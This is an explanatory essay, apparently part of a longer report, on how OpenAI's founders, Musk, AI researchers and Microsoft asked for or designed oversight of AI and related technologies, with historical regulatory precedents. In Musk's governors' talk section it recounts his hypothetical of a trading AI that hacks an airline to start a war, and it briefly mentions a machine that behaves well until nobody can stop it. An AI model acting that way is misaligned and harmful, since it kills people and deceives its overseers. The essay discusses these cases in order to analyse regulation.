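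OpenAI opened in December 2015, but the letter did not follow. The lawyers on both sides referred to it without quoting it, and no draft seems to have become public. Altman's blog is the best guide to what it probably contained. Hassabis had heard that the letter was for the President and called for regulation, but it is unknown whether it asked for a new agency, as the blog did.

### The controls OpenAI planned for itself

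While the letter was on hold, Altman and Musk discussed how to govern the laboratory. Under the June plan, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Altman's proposed members had all made their names in technology, and none held elected office: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

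In October, Altman suggested a Safety Board that would act as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to Field. He and Musk would be its first two members and might add three more over the following year. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

Requiring a second person's approval protects people only if that person can say no to the first. In November Altman planned a main board consisting of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, the Google researcher who became OpenAI's chief scientist, with two outsiders to follow. If both plans had gone ahead, the two members of the Safety Board would have held two of the three seats on the main board until the outsiders joined, enough to pass any release they both wanted. A regulator would at least have been someone the laboratory had not chosen. The Safety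 Board would have had one advantage over a regulator, though, because it could have seen everything and stopped a release the same day, which no US agency had the staff or legal power to do in 2015.

The November plan also included a bylaw requiring staff to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Employment contracts would refer to the rule, so a researcher who broke it could have been fired or sued. But the rule covered only release. It would not have required anyone to stop training a system, keep it on isolated computers or show the code to outsiders, which were the precautions Altman had wanted the law to impose. The directors would also have decided which technologies the rule covered, and boards can usually amend their own bylaws. The closest thing to an outside enforcer was a state attorney general, who can act when a charity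 abandons its purpose but does not inspect software.

The founders' other safeguard was to spread the technology widely. Altman called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation promised to open-source the technology for the public benefit "when applicable". If this worked, it would prevent Google or anyone else from having the only powerful system, which is hard for a safety regulator to do. The drawback is that nobody can recall a program once people have copied it, whereas an agency can recall a faulty car or withdraw a company's licence.

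Sutskever soon accepted part of this objection. In January 2016, after Musk passed on an email recommending Slate Star Codex's criticism of making AI open, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be "less open" as the laboratory got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI acted on the idea in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released smaller versions in stages and the complete model that November. In the meantime, two young computer scientists published what they described as a copy, which OpenAI had no power to stop.

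The founders also disagreed about who would have control. In September 2017, during talks about a for-profit company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with capped returns in March 2019, according to OpenAI's timeline. In July 2017, Brockman had outlined a future in which OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of that year, a for-profit from 2018, and then a government project, with question marks for the date. He saw the government as an eventual partner or owner, whereas Altman's post had described it as an inspector.

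### What OpenAI and its staff asked of governments

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, contained no requests to governments. In it, the company promised to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. The promise was a private answer to the argument that no company can slow down alone, because OpenAI was offering to drop out of the race by itself, on conditions that only it would judge.

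The Charter also says that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, and that advocacy alone would be insufficient. Altman had put the laboratory ahead of the letter in 2015 as a matter of timing, whereas the Charter gave a reason of principle for putting building AI ahead of advocacy.

OpenAI's staff did begin to approach governments. Brockman testified to Congress in June 2018. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it recommended that governments consider more systematically measuring progress in AI capabilities and tracking the technology's spread and effects.

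In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto law professor who advised the company, argued that governments lacked the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI and should rely on private regulators for both. A government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate. It would then license private regulators that could show their methods achieved that result, and require AI companies to pay for the services of one of them. The regulators would compete for customers, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed. Clark and Hadfield worked through the example of commercial drones, whose image-recognition software an attacker can fool with small changes to what the camera sees.

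The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they were paid by the banks whose securities they rated. Clark and Hadfield relied on the government to detect lax regulators, which is reasonable where officials can count failures. Suppose a government tolerates one serious drone crash per million flights. A private regulator whose customers make 20 million flights a year should see about 20 crashes, and if it sees 60, officials have grounds to close it. The scheme suits products in use much better than SMI, because the disaster Altman feared would happen at most once, so officials could not judge a regulator by counting failures.

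*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which OpenAI staff wrote with dozens of outside researchers, dealt mainly with how developers could let others check their claims, such as through independent audits and rewards for finding faults. Its main request to governments was funding for academic computing power, so that university researchers could test companies' claims about their systems.

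In August 2021, Clark and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. The paper expanded on the request OpenAI had made with GPT-2, but it did not come from OpenAI, since Clark had by then left and co-founded Anthropic. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build permanent teams to measure what AI systems can do and what happens when people use them. Officials could then notice a dangerous trend early and have evidence when writing rules.

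This idea resembles the first task of Altman's proposed agency, which was to observe progress, but it gives officials no power to make a company show them anything. They could do much of the work with published research, standard tests and systems already on sale, which made the idea cheap and fairly uncontroversial. They would learn little about unreleased systems, though, which is why Altman had wanted companies to demonstrate their systems to regulators periodically. None of these papers repeated his other main request, that the law require precautions while a company is still building a system.

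### Altman's relative silence

Altman said little in public about regulating AI between 2016 and 2022, although he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. In a *New Yorker* profile of October 2016, he said OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, because otherwise people would ask why its founders got to decide their future. An elected board would have been a better check than a Safety Board of two friends, but OpenAI never held the elections.

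Altman made his most detailed policy proposal of these years in *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay of March 2021. He predicted that AI would do more and more of the work people do and that wealth would move from workers to the owners of companies and land. He wanted the United States to tax large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and distribute the proceeds to every adult. He wanted the tax in place before the jobs disappeared, but he did not call for oversight of AI developers or return to the agency he had proposed in 2015.

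Altman gave no reason for dropping the subject. OpenAI had raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and was selling access to its models, so binding rules could now hurt its business. However, he had asked governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, and GPT-3, the company's main product, was nowhere near that.

### The 2022 paper to the European Union

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law whose heaviest duties fell on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. By 2022 officials were arguing about how to classify general-purpose systems like OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers can adapt to almost any use. OpenAI sent them a seven-page paper that September, and the public learned of it in June 2023, when *TIME* published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

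OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have counted a system as high-risk if it generated text or images that people might mistake for human work. OpenAI thought it was enough to require companies to label such material and tell users when they were dealing with a machine. The paper described the company's own precautions against misuse at some length, and critics quoted by *TIME* took this as a request to let OpenAI regulate itself.

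OpenAI's position is defensible because the maker of a general tool cannot foresee everything its customers will do, and an employer who uses GPT-3 to rank job applicants knows much more about that use than OpenAI does. But the employer cannot examine the training data or repair the model, so a law that regulates only the use gives the duty to the party least able to carry it out.

The paper did not strictly contradict Altman's 2015 post, in which he asked for rules on SMI that would slow other innovation as little as possible. However, general-purpose models were also OpenAI's route towards AGI. A law covering only their uses would have missed the stage he had worried about most, when a company is still building the system.

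The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default and gave their makers a shorter list of duties. OpenAI had asked for something close to that, but its influence is hard to measure because Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction. OpenAI told *TIME* that it sent the paper because European policymakers had asked for its views.

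## Musk's proposal: government insight first, then rules, then the power to halt development

While OpenAI's requests to governments grew narrower, Musk kept asking for government power over the companies that build AI. Unlike Altman, who had set out his proposal in an essay, Musk described his piecemeal, in answers at conferences, in interviews, on a call with Tesla's investors and on Twitter, and its parts are not always consistent.

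At MIT in October 2014, Musk suggested national and perhaps international oversight of AI to keep people from doing "something very foolish", CSER reported that week. Some months earlier, he had joined the advisory board of CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. He had also invested in Vicarious, an AI start-up, which he explained as a way to keep an eye on the risks. An investor can ask to see what a laboratory is doing, but governments had no comparable access, and Musk later made that gap the starting point of his proposal.

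Musk gave his fullest account on 15 July 2017 at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. By then he had co-founded OpenAI and, according to Fortune (2023), used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to make his appeal. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, interviewed him in front of more than thirty other governors and asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk thought they would eventually do everything better than people, but he spent most of his answer on regulation.

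### Why he wanted to reverse the usual order

Musk told the governors that regulation normally follows harm. Bad things happen, the public protests, and many years later the government sets up an agency, while companies that dislike taking orders resist it. He thought this was bad but tolerable for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and contaminated food, which hurt some people but did not endanger society. He believed AI threatened civilisation as a whole, and that rules had to come first because a government that waited for harm would react too late.

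The argument depends on the claim that AI's first serious harm would leave no chance to regulate it afterward, yet Musk's examples were mostly of smaller disasters. He complained that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, but such killings would be the sort of warning that has produced laws before. He also described an AI that starts a war with fake news and forged press releases, but most wars leave governments able to legislate. Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well until nobody can stop it, would have supported Musk's conclusion much better, though Musk did not mention it.

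John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, gave a different reason for acting early. He told NPR a few days later that once a government starts to regulate an industry, "everyone's got a self-interest", because a rule takes something from somebody who has it. KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) carried the interview. This reason holds even if AI threatens no one's survival, and it applies to most new technologies. Its weakness in 2017 was that Google and Facebook already had a great deal to lose.

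Musk did not generally favor regulation. AP reported that on the day he spoke, he also asked some governors to lift the state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Earlier in the session he had called regulations immortal, because nobody goes back to remove them when they stop making sense. His example was an early rule, in many states by his account, that somebody carry a lantern well ahead of every automobile. A similar British law from 1865 required a person to walk in front of any self-propelled vehicle, and Parliament did not exempt light motor cars until 1896. These were proactive rules, written by people who feared a new machine before they understood it. Musk recommended that governments review old rules periodically, but he did not suggest an expiry date for the AI rules he wanted.

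### Aviation as the model, and the order to pause

Musk's model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and licenses SpaceX's launches. He asked the governors to imagine abolishing it and trusting manufacturers not to cut corners in a quarter when profits were down. He thought even extreme libertarians would want somebody to oversee the aircraft companies.

Musk cited car regulators along with the FAA, but the two systems work differently. The FAA must approve the design of a new airliner before it carries passengers. American car makers certify their own cars, and the highway safety agency steps in afterwards, mainly by ordering recalls. Musk's proposal for AI was much closer to the aviation system. Because companies were racing, he said, the regulator had to tell all of them to "pause and make sure this is safe" and let them continue once it was convinced.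 Without an order to everyone, shareholders would ask why their company was developing AI more slowly than its competitor.

Musk's proposal amounts to licensing, although he did not use the word. It is also stricter than FAA regulation, because it would apply to companies still building AI, whereas an aircraft maker can design whatever it likes on its own computers.

The comparison shows that the public will accept a regulator that can keep a product off the market, and that an industry can prosper under one. But it isn't evidence that regulation can come before harm, because Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Many later aviation rules were also responses to particular crashes.

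Even an established regulator can lack insight. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would start without the staff, legal powers and decades of experience with Boeing that the FAA had, and it would be judging systems whose makers cannot fully explain them.

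In December 2020 SpaceX launched a test flight of its Starship rocket even though the FAA had refused to waive a limit on risk to the public. The FAA then halted further flights until the company had investigated and corrected what went wrong. The agency could do that because a rocket launch is impossible to hide, whereas a company can train an AI system in an ordinary data centre without anyone outside noticing.

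### What the governors asked him

Hickenlooper, who had written down Musk's remark about existential risk, asked how leaders should deal with something so large. Musk replied that they should first learn as much as possible. He pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go years before many people expected it, and to robots that learned to walk within hours. These were poor examples of what a government was missing, since the companies and researchers had publicised both. He must have meant insight into work that laboratories had not published.

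He then told a story about an AI whose goal is to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It buys defence companies, bets against companies that sell consumer goods, and starts a war. To do this it hacks an airline's routing server, sends a passenger jet over a war zone and tells the people below that an enemy aircraft is coming. Musk stressed that this was hypothetical. The story illustrates well how a harmless-sounding goal can lead to mass killing, but it is hard to see which rule follows from it, since hacking an airline was already a crime. A safeguard such as keeping trading programs away from other companies' networks might help, and Altman had asked for something like that in 2015, but Musk did not connect his story to such a safeguard.

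Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was the more sceptical questioner. He had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, and he was surprised that Musk wanted new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". If someone announced a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, he said, people would demand a ban, and then nobody would have natural gas. He still did not understand "what type of regulations, beyond slow down", Musk had in mind. (Eight months later Ducey suspended Uber's self-driving tests in Arizona, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.)

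The history behind Ducey's example begins in March 1937, when a leak of odourless gas blew up a school in New London, Texas, and killed about 300 people, most of them children. Texas let companies keep selling the gas but made them add a smell so that people would notice leaks. This cheap regulation went beyond "slow down", but the state wrote it after the explosion, and Musk's complaint was that rules come after harm.

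Musk proposed an agency to Ducey rather than a rule. "Right now the government does not even have insight", he said, and the agency's first job would be to get it. In The Singju Post's transcript he recommends "a standard regulatory agency", but "standard" is probably a mishearing of "stand up", meaning set up. Reporters who covered the session understood it that way. GeekWire wrote that he wanted the federal government to create an agency at once, and Higgins, in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, reported that the agency would first gain insight and then make rules. Another transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, closely matches The Singju Post's on the earlier argument about proactive regulation and the pause, but it stops before the governors' questions.

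Musk reasonably wanted officials to understand AI before they wrote rules for it. But he had already told them that "once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid, as they should be". An agency that expects to find danger is likely to read ambiguous evidence as alarming, and governors who doubted the danger had little reason to create such an agency.

Musk also expected AI companies, "most of them, not mine", to "squawk" that regulation would stifle innovation and drive the work to China. He answered that the FAA had not driven Boeing to China, and that regulation had not driven the car makers there either. This is a fair reply to the threat of companies leaving, but it does not address a competitor that is already in China.

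### Insight and oversight

Less than three weeks later, on Tesla's quarterly call with investors, Musk made the proposal sound milder. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had criticised his remarks in the meantime. Musk told an analyst that AI terrified him and that any risk to the public deserved at least insight from the government, which "is different from oversight" (Tesla, *TSLA Q2 2017 Earnings Call*, 2017). He said the government should understand what is going on and then decide which rules are appropriate. He also said that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI and that he thought it had great benefits. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, took this as an attempt to "dial things back a bit".

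The two statements are compatible if a pause lasts only until a system passes inspection. But on the call he left out the order to pause, which was the most forceful part of what he had told the governors. Someone who heard only the August version could have supported the plan thinking it was just a study.

Insight is also harder to separate from oversight than Musk made it sound. Officials who want to see what a company has kept to itself need the power to demand it and to penalise refusal, which is already binding power over developers. In June 2021, for example, the highway safety agency ordered Tesla and other companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems, the most serious within a day. The companies had to obey, even though the order did not change how anyone designed a car. A similar duty would be harder to write for AI laboratories, which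 have no event as recognisable as a crash to report.

In March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, Musk again called for a public body that would first gain insight and then provide oversight. That September he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that regulation usually begins after somebody dies. An outcry and an investigation follow, he said, and years later come "some sort of insights committee", rule-making and finally oversight. The Singju Post's transcript shows that he was describing the usual process, which he thought far too slow for AI, and was not proposing the committee himself. He said he had tried for years to persuade people, but "nobody listened".

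Two months later, in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, Musk proposed a government committee that would spend a year or two gaining insight into AI and then write rules in consultation with the industry. His plan keeps the same stages as the normal course of regulation but puts them before the first death.

Moving these steps earlier does not make them faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the 16 significant rules it studied had taken about four years each on average. Musk had told Rogan, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous", but his own plan could easily have taken six, with two years of study and four of rule-making. If it had started in January 2018, it would have ended in January 2024, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, not counting the time Congress would have needed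 to pass a law.

In February 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that all organisations developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla. Asked whether he meant regulation by national governments or by a global body such as the United Nations, he said both. This was a real concession, because approval in advance would have been far stricter than the car law that Tesla worked under. That October the company sent a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to a small group of customers without needing a regulator's permission.

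### The race argument in numbers

A small example with invented numbers shows what has to be true for Musk's argument about racing companies to work.

Suppose that companies A and B compete for sales worth 100, and each can develop AI carefully or fast. If they choose the same speed, each sells 50. If only one goes fast, it sells 90 and the other sells 10. A disaster would cost each company 1,000. Both believe that every company going fast adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which is an expected loss of 20 for each of them. Subtracting the expected losses from the sales gives:

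| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A −10, B 70 |
| **A goes fast** | A 70, B −10 | A 10, B 10 |

Suppose company A is better off by 20 if it goes fast, whatever company B does, and B is in the same position. Both go fast and get 10 each, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. Musk described this situation, and a rule that applies to both companies fixes it. Any fine above 20 for going fast makes care the better choice for each company, so both get 50 instead of 10.

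The fine needed to deter violations depends on how often officials catch them. If they catch only one violation in four, the fine has to be above 80, and if they catch none, no fine is large enough. Musk's scheme therefore still needs government insight after the rules exist, since a regulator that cannot tell who is developing AI quickly cannot enforce a pause.

The same numbers raise a difficulty for Musk's argument. Going fast brings a company an extra 40 in sales, but if each fast company added ten percentage points to the chance of disaster, the expected loss would be 100. Neither company would then want to race, whatever the other did. So companies will race towards a disaster that would also ruin them only if they think it is unlikely or expect others to bear most of the loss.

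If companies underestimate the danger, good evidence might persuade them to slow down, and insight could be enough. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people it harms, and a company that understands this and goes ahead anyway will stop only for a binding rule. Musk's talk of shareholders suggests that he had this second kind of company in mind, while his remark that awareness would make people afraid fits companies that underestimate the danger.

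Suppose there is a third developer, C, in a country that the rule does not reach. If all three go fast, the chance of a disaster is six points. Holding back A and B reduces it to C's two points, so the rule still makes everyone safer, although A and B will lose customers to C and lobby for repeal. The rule makes a disaster more likely if C becomes so dangerous once it is ahead that it adds more than six points alone, for instance because it takes fewer precautions and now reaches the risky abilities first. If C is years behind, the rule works well until C catches up.

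Aviation partly avoids this problem, for a reason that only partly applies to AI. Boeing has a large foreign competitor in Airbus, but airliners have to land, and any country can refuse entry to aircraft that it considers unsafe. A foreign manufacturer that wants American customers must therefore meet American standards. Governments can also bar unsafe AI products that companies sell openly, but they cannot use this power to control a system that a foreign laboratory keeps for its own use, or one whose code anyone can download.

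### Does law really follow harm?

Musk was right about the history of seat belts, the example he gave Rogan. American car makers resisted mandatory seat belts for years although the benefit was obvious, and the federal government did not require them in new cars until 1968, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads every year.

Drug law fits his pattern less well. In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had checked the mixture's taste and smell but had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required it to. Officials could seize the medicine only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938, less than a year after the deaths, Congress required manufacturers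 to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it.

So the law followed the harm, but not by many years. The long delay came before the deaths, as a bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. That is worse for anyone who fears a disaster without survivors, because it took deaths to get the bill passed.

The 1938 law also shows that a rule made in reaction to one product can prevent harm from the next. Under it, an application took effect automatically unless officials objected within a fixed period, normally 60 days. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the sedative thalidomide for the Food and Drug Administration from 1960, kept sending the application back as incomplete, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. In Europe and elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval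 and required officials to approve a new drug before it could be sold. Musk's regulator, who must be "convinced" before a company can proceed, resembles the 1962 version. The United States adopted that version only after two disasters, and for products that officials knew how to test.

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 is an example of an early law. It put nuclear technology under a civilian commission and made the government the owner of nearly all material that could fuel a bomb, before there was any nuclear power industry or any reactor accident that had harmed the public. But Congress was hardly acting before harm, since the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki a year earlier had killed well over 100,000 people. The government also already had insight, because it had built the technology and the scientists who understood it were government employees or had just left.

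The act also had drawbacks. It barred companies from owning reactors until Congress rewrote it in 1954 to let them do so under licence. It also could not bind the Soviet Union, the outsider in the table. The United States proposed international control of nuclear energy at the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused the terms and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Genetic engineering is a better precedent for Musk than either of these. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the next February to discuss the risks, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines, although nobody was known to have been harmed. The institutes relaxed the guidelines within a few years as the work proved safer than people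 had feared.

It worked because of conditions that were mostly absent from AI in 2017. Berg's group named the experiments it wanted stopped, such as putting genes for new toxins into bacteria. One agency paid for much of the research and could withdraw its money from laboratories that ignored the guidelines. Private companies mostly followed the guidelines too, though they did not have to. Musk's claim about history is therefore generally true but has exceptions. In both early cases, the government already had the knowledge or the money that an AI agency would have had to obtain from private companies.

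### The body, the trigger and the standard

Musk changed his mind about which institution should oversee AI, or at least did not think the choice important. He proposed a regulatory agency in July 2017, a public body in March 2018 and a government committee that November. A committee can write a report in a year, but it cannot order a company to stop. The governors could not have given him what he described either, because a state has no authority over laboratories in other states. His answers in Providence left out international oversight, which he raised again only in his 2020 tweet.

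He also never said what would set off a pause. He used "AI" for Tesla's driving software, a Go program and a system that might outthink its makers. If every company had to stop on the same day, their relative positions would not change, but harmless work would stop too. If each company instead had to stop when its system reached some dangerous ability, a company that was a year ahead and waited nine months for approval would restart only three months ahead. The leader would therefore have a strong reason to conceal how good its system was, even though officials would need insight into that company most.

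The largest gap in Musk's proposal was the lack of a safety standard. When the FAA certifies an airliner, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean about one chance in a billion per hour of flight. They can apply that figure because they know how often parts fail and can count the hours. Musk's regulators only had to be convinced that a system was safe, and in 2017 nobody had a comparable measure for AI. An agency with the power he described could have approved nearly everything or nearly nothing, and a company it rejected would not have known what to fix.

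## Requests for rules on particular uses: weapons, facial recognition and high-risk products

Some technology executives, including Musk on weapons, asked for rules on particular uses. These requests avoided much of the vagueness of broader proposals, in which Altman never defined the machines his agency was supposed to watch and Musk never said how safe a system had to be. A law that requires police to get a warrant before tracking someone by facial recognition specifies the use, the duty and who must carry it out, and a judge can tell whether officers had a warrant without understanding the software.

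Rules on particular uses leave companies free to build whatever they like, which suited the companies that asked for them. Supporters of these rules also had less to prove than Altman, because the harms were smaller and people could already see or easily imagine them.

### Autonomous weapons

The first prominent request of this kind was also the most drastic. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped to organise the letter, reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people signed at the start. Musk was one of the celebrities who signed, according to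 Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

The letter defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. This includes an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who match a description, but not a cruise missile or a drone whose pilot makes every targeting decision. The word "offensive" seems to exempt defensive systems such as the Phalanx guns on American warships, which can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor's approval. "Meaningful human control" is much vaguer. An operator who approves a target every 20 seconds technically makes every decision but can hardly think about any of them for long.

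The signatories used a version of the race argument. They thought that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race was virtually inevitable, and that the weapons would then reach terrorists and dictators because they need no rare or expensive materials. Their precedents included the treaty on blinding lasers, which countries adopted in 1995, before any army had made such weapons standard equipment. The treaty is a good example of a rule that came before most of the harm, but armies gave up little by accepting it, and a laser designed to blind people is fairly easy to recognise. Autonomous weapons can be harder to recognise, because a drone that needs its operator's approval to fire may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting.

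The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), came from company founders in August 2017 and was milder. The convention, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, and the blinding-laser treaty is one of its protocols. Its members had recently set up a group of government experts to discuss autonomous weapons. The founders asked the participating countries to work hard to find ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and avoid their destabilising effects. They also asked them to double their efforts at the group's first meeting, which the UN had postponed from August to November because a few countries had not paid their contributions.

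IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* counted 116 founders from 26 countries among the letter's signatories, including Musk and the DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The word "ban" does not appear in the letter, and Fortune (2017) noticed that the request for a ban came from the accompanying press release. The letter clearly identifies the use it concerns but leaves the duty to act to the diplomats. The founders offered their engineers' technical advice, but they did not promise to refuse military work or to build their products so that armies could not adapt them.

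### What the weapons talks have produced

The experts have been meeting ever since, and in 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. By 2023 they had concluded that countries must not deploy weapons that cannot comply with international law, and should limit the types of target these systems attack and how long and how widely they operate, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The ban on deploying unlawful weapons mostly repeats existing law. The limits on targets and duration are more useful because commanders can follow them and investigators can check afterwards whether they did.

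Even the definition took a long time. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This is very close to the definition in the 2015 letter, and the experts accepted it only provisionally, because no part of the text would be final until all of it was.

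They finished the rest on 4 September 2026 and adopted their report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript (2026) of their chairman's remarks to a preparatory committee. The report includes agreed elements for an international instrument but leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. In the autumn, 163 countries voted for negotiations at the UN General Assembly, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

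The convention's members then met in Geneva for a week in November 2026 and failed to open negotiations on a treaty. They gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the mandate uses "elaborate", according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

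The main obstacle is that the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. About 100 countries, more than three quarters of the members, wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, but opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel was enough to prevent them. Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines did. That treaty led many countries to destroy their stockpiles, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if the countries that build most of them stayed out, and the 2015 signatories had warned that a single major power could start an arms race.

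The signatories correctly expected such weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades". By November 2026, activists told reporters that armies had used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. Autonomous weapons are a discouraging test for proactive regulation because there is still no dedicated rule after more than a decade of talks, even though the request came early, the danger was easy to explain, and most governments agreed with the request. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law covers these weapons, so armies must still distinguish civilians from soldiers.

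### Microsoft's campaign on facial recognition

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had an easier task, because a single legislature could pass the rules he wanted on facial recognition. He began calling for them in July 2018, a few weeks after an outcry over a company blog post about a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In the post, Microsoft had mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition, and the outcry came while the government was separating migrant children from their parents. Smith replied that the contract covered email, calendars and similar office work.

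Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018) asked for regulation. It proposed that Congress create a bipartisan expert commission and listed eight questions for lawmakers, including whether the police should need other evidence besides a face match, whether the law should set a minimum accuracy, and whether shops should have to post a notice. It argued that it was more sensible for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate the government. It also argued that if one or several companies held back, others would go on selling. This is the race argument again, but it is easier to defend here than in Musk's case, because a police force that Microsoft turned away could buy from someone else.

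By December, Smith thought the time for study was over. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, he asked governments to start passing laws in 2019, because after five years the technology would have spread too far to control easily. He proposed duties to address each of three problems: bias, loss of privacy and mass surveillance by governments.

To address bias, companies selling facial recognition would have to explain its limits in plain language and let outsiders test it and publish the results. Anyone using it to make a decision with serious consequences for a person would need a qualified human to review the match first. To protect privacy, shops and websites would have to display a clear notice, and a customer who went in anyway would be treated as having consented. To limit surveillance, the police could use the technology to track a particular person in public only with a court order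 or in an emergency that threatened life or serious injury.

The testing rule was probably the best of these. Smith pointed out that some companies did not make their products available to academics, and some had rejected unfavourable tests as badly done. Buyers cannot choose the more accurate product if nobody is allowed to compare them. Microsoft also expected to do well in such tests, since its algorithms had just ranked at or near the top of the 127 in a government evaluation.

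The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, the local branch of a national civil rights group, answered within a week with *The best way to prevent a surveillance state* (2018). It praised Smith for admitting the dangers but rejected his assumption that widespread use was inevitable. It wanted Congress to suspend government use of facial recognition while the public decided whether to allow it at all, and Microsoft to stop selling the technology to governments in the meantime.

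The ACLU's objection to the notice rule is convincing. If the only grocery shop in a neighbourhood scans faces, a person who cannot easily travel elsewhere has no real choice. Its objection to testing is deeper, because if the police already watch some groups more than others, an accurate system can make discrimination worse by helping them do so more efficiently. It also noticed that Smith wanted limits on tracking "specified individuals", which could leave the police free to scan everybody.

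### Washington State's law

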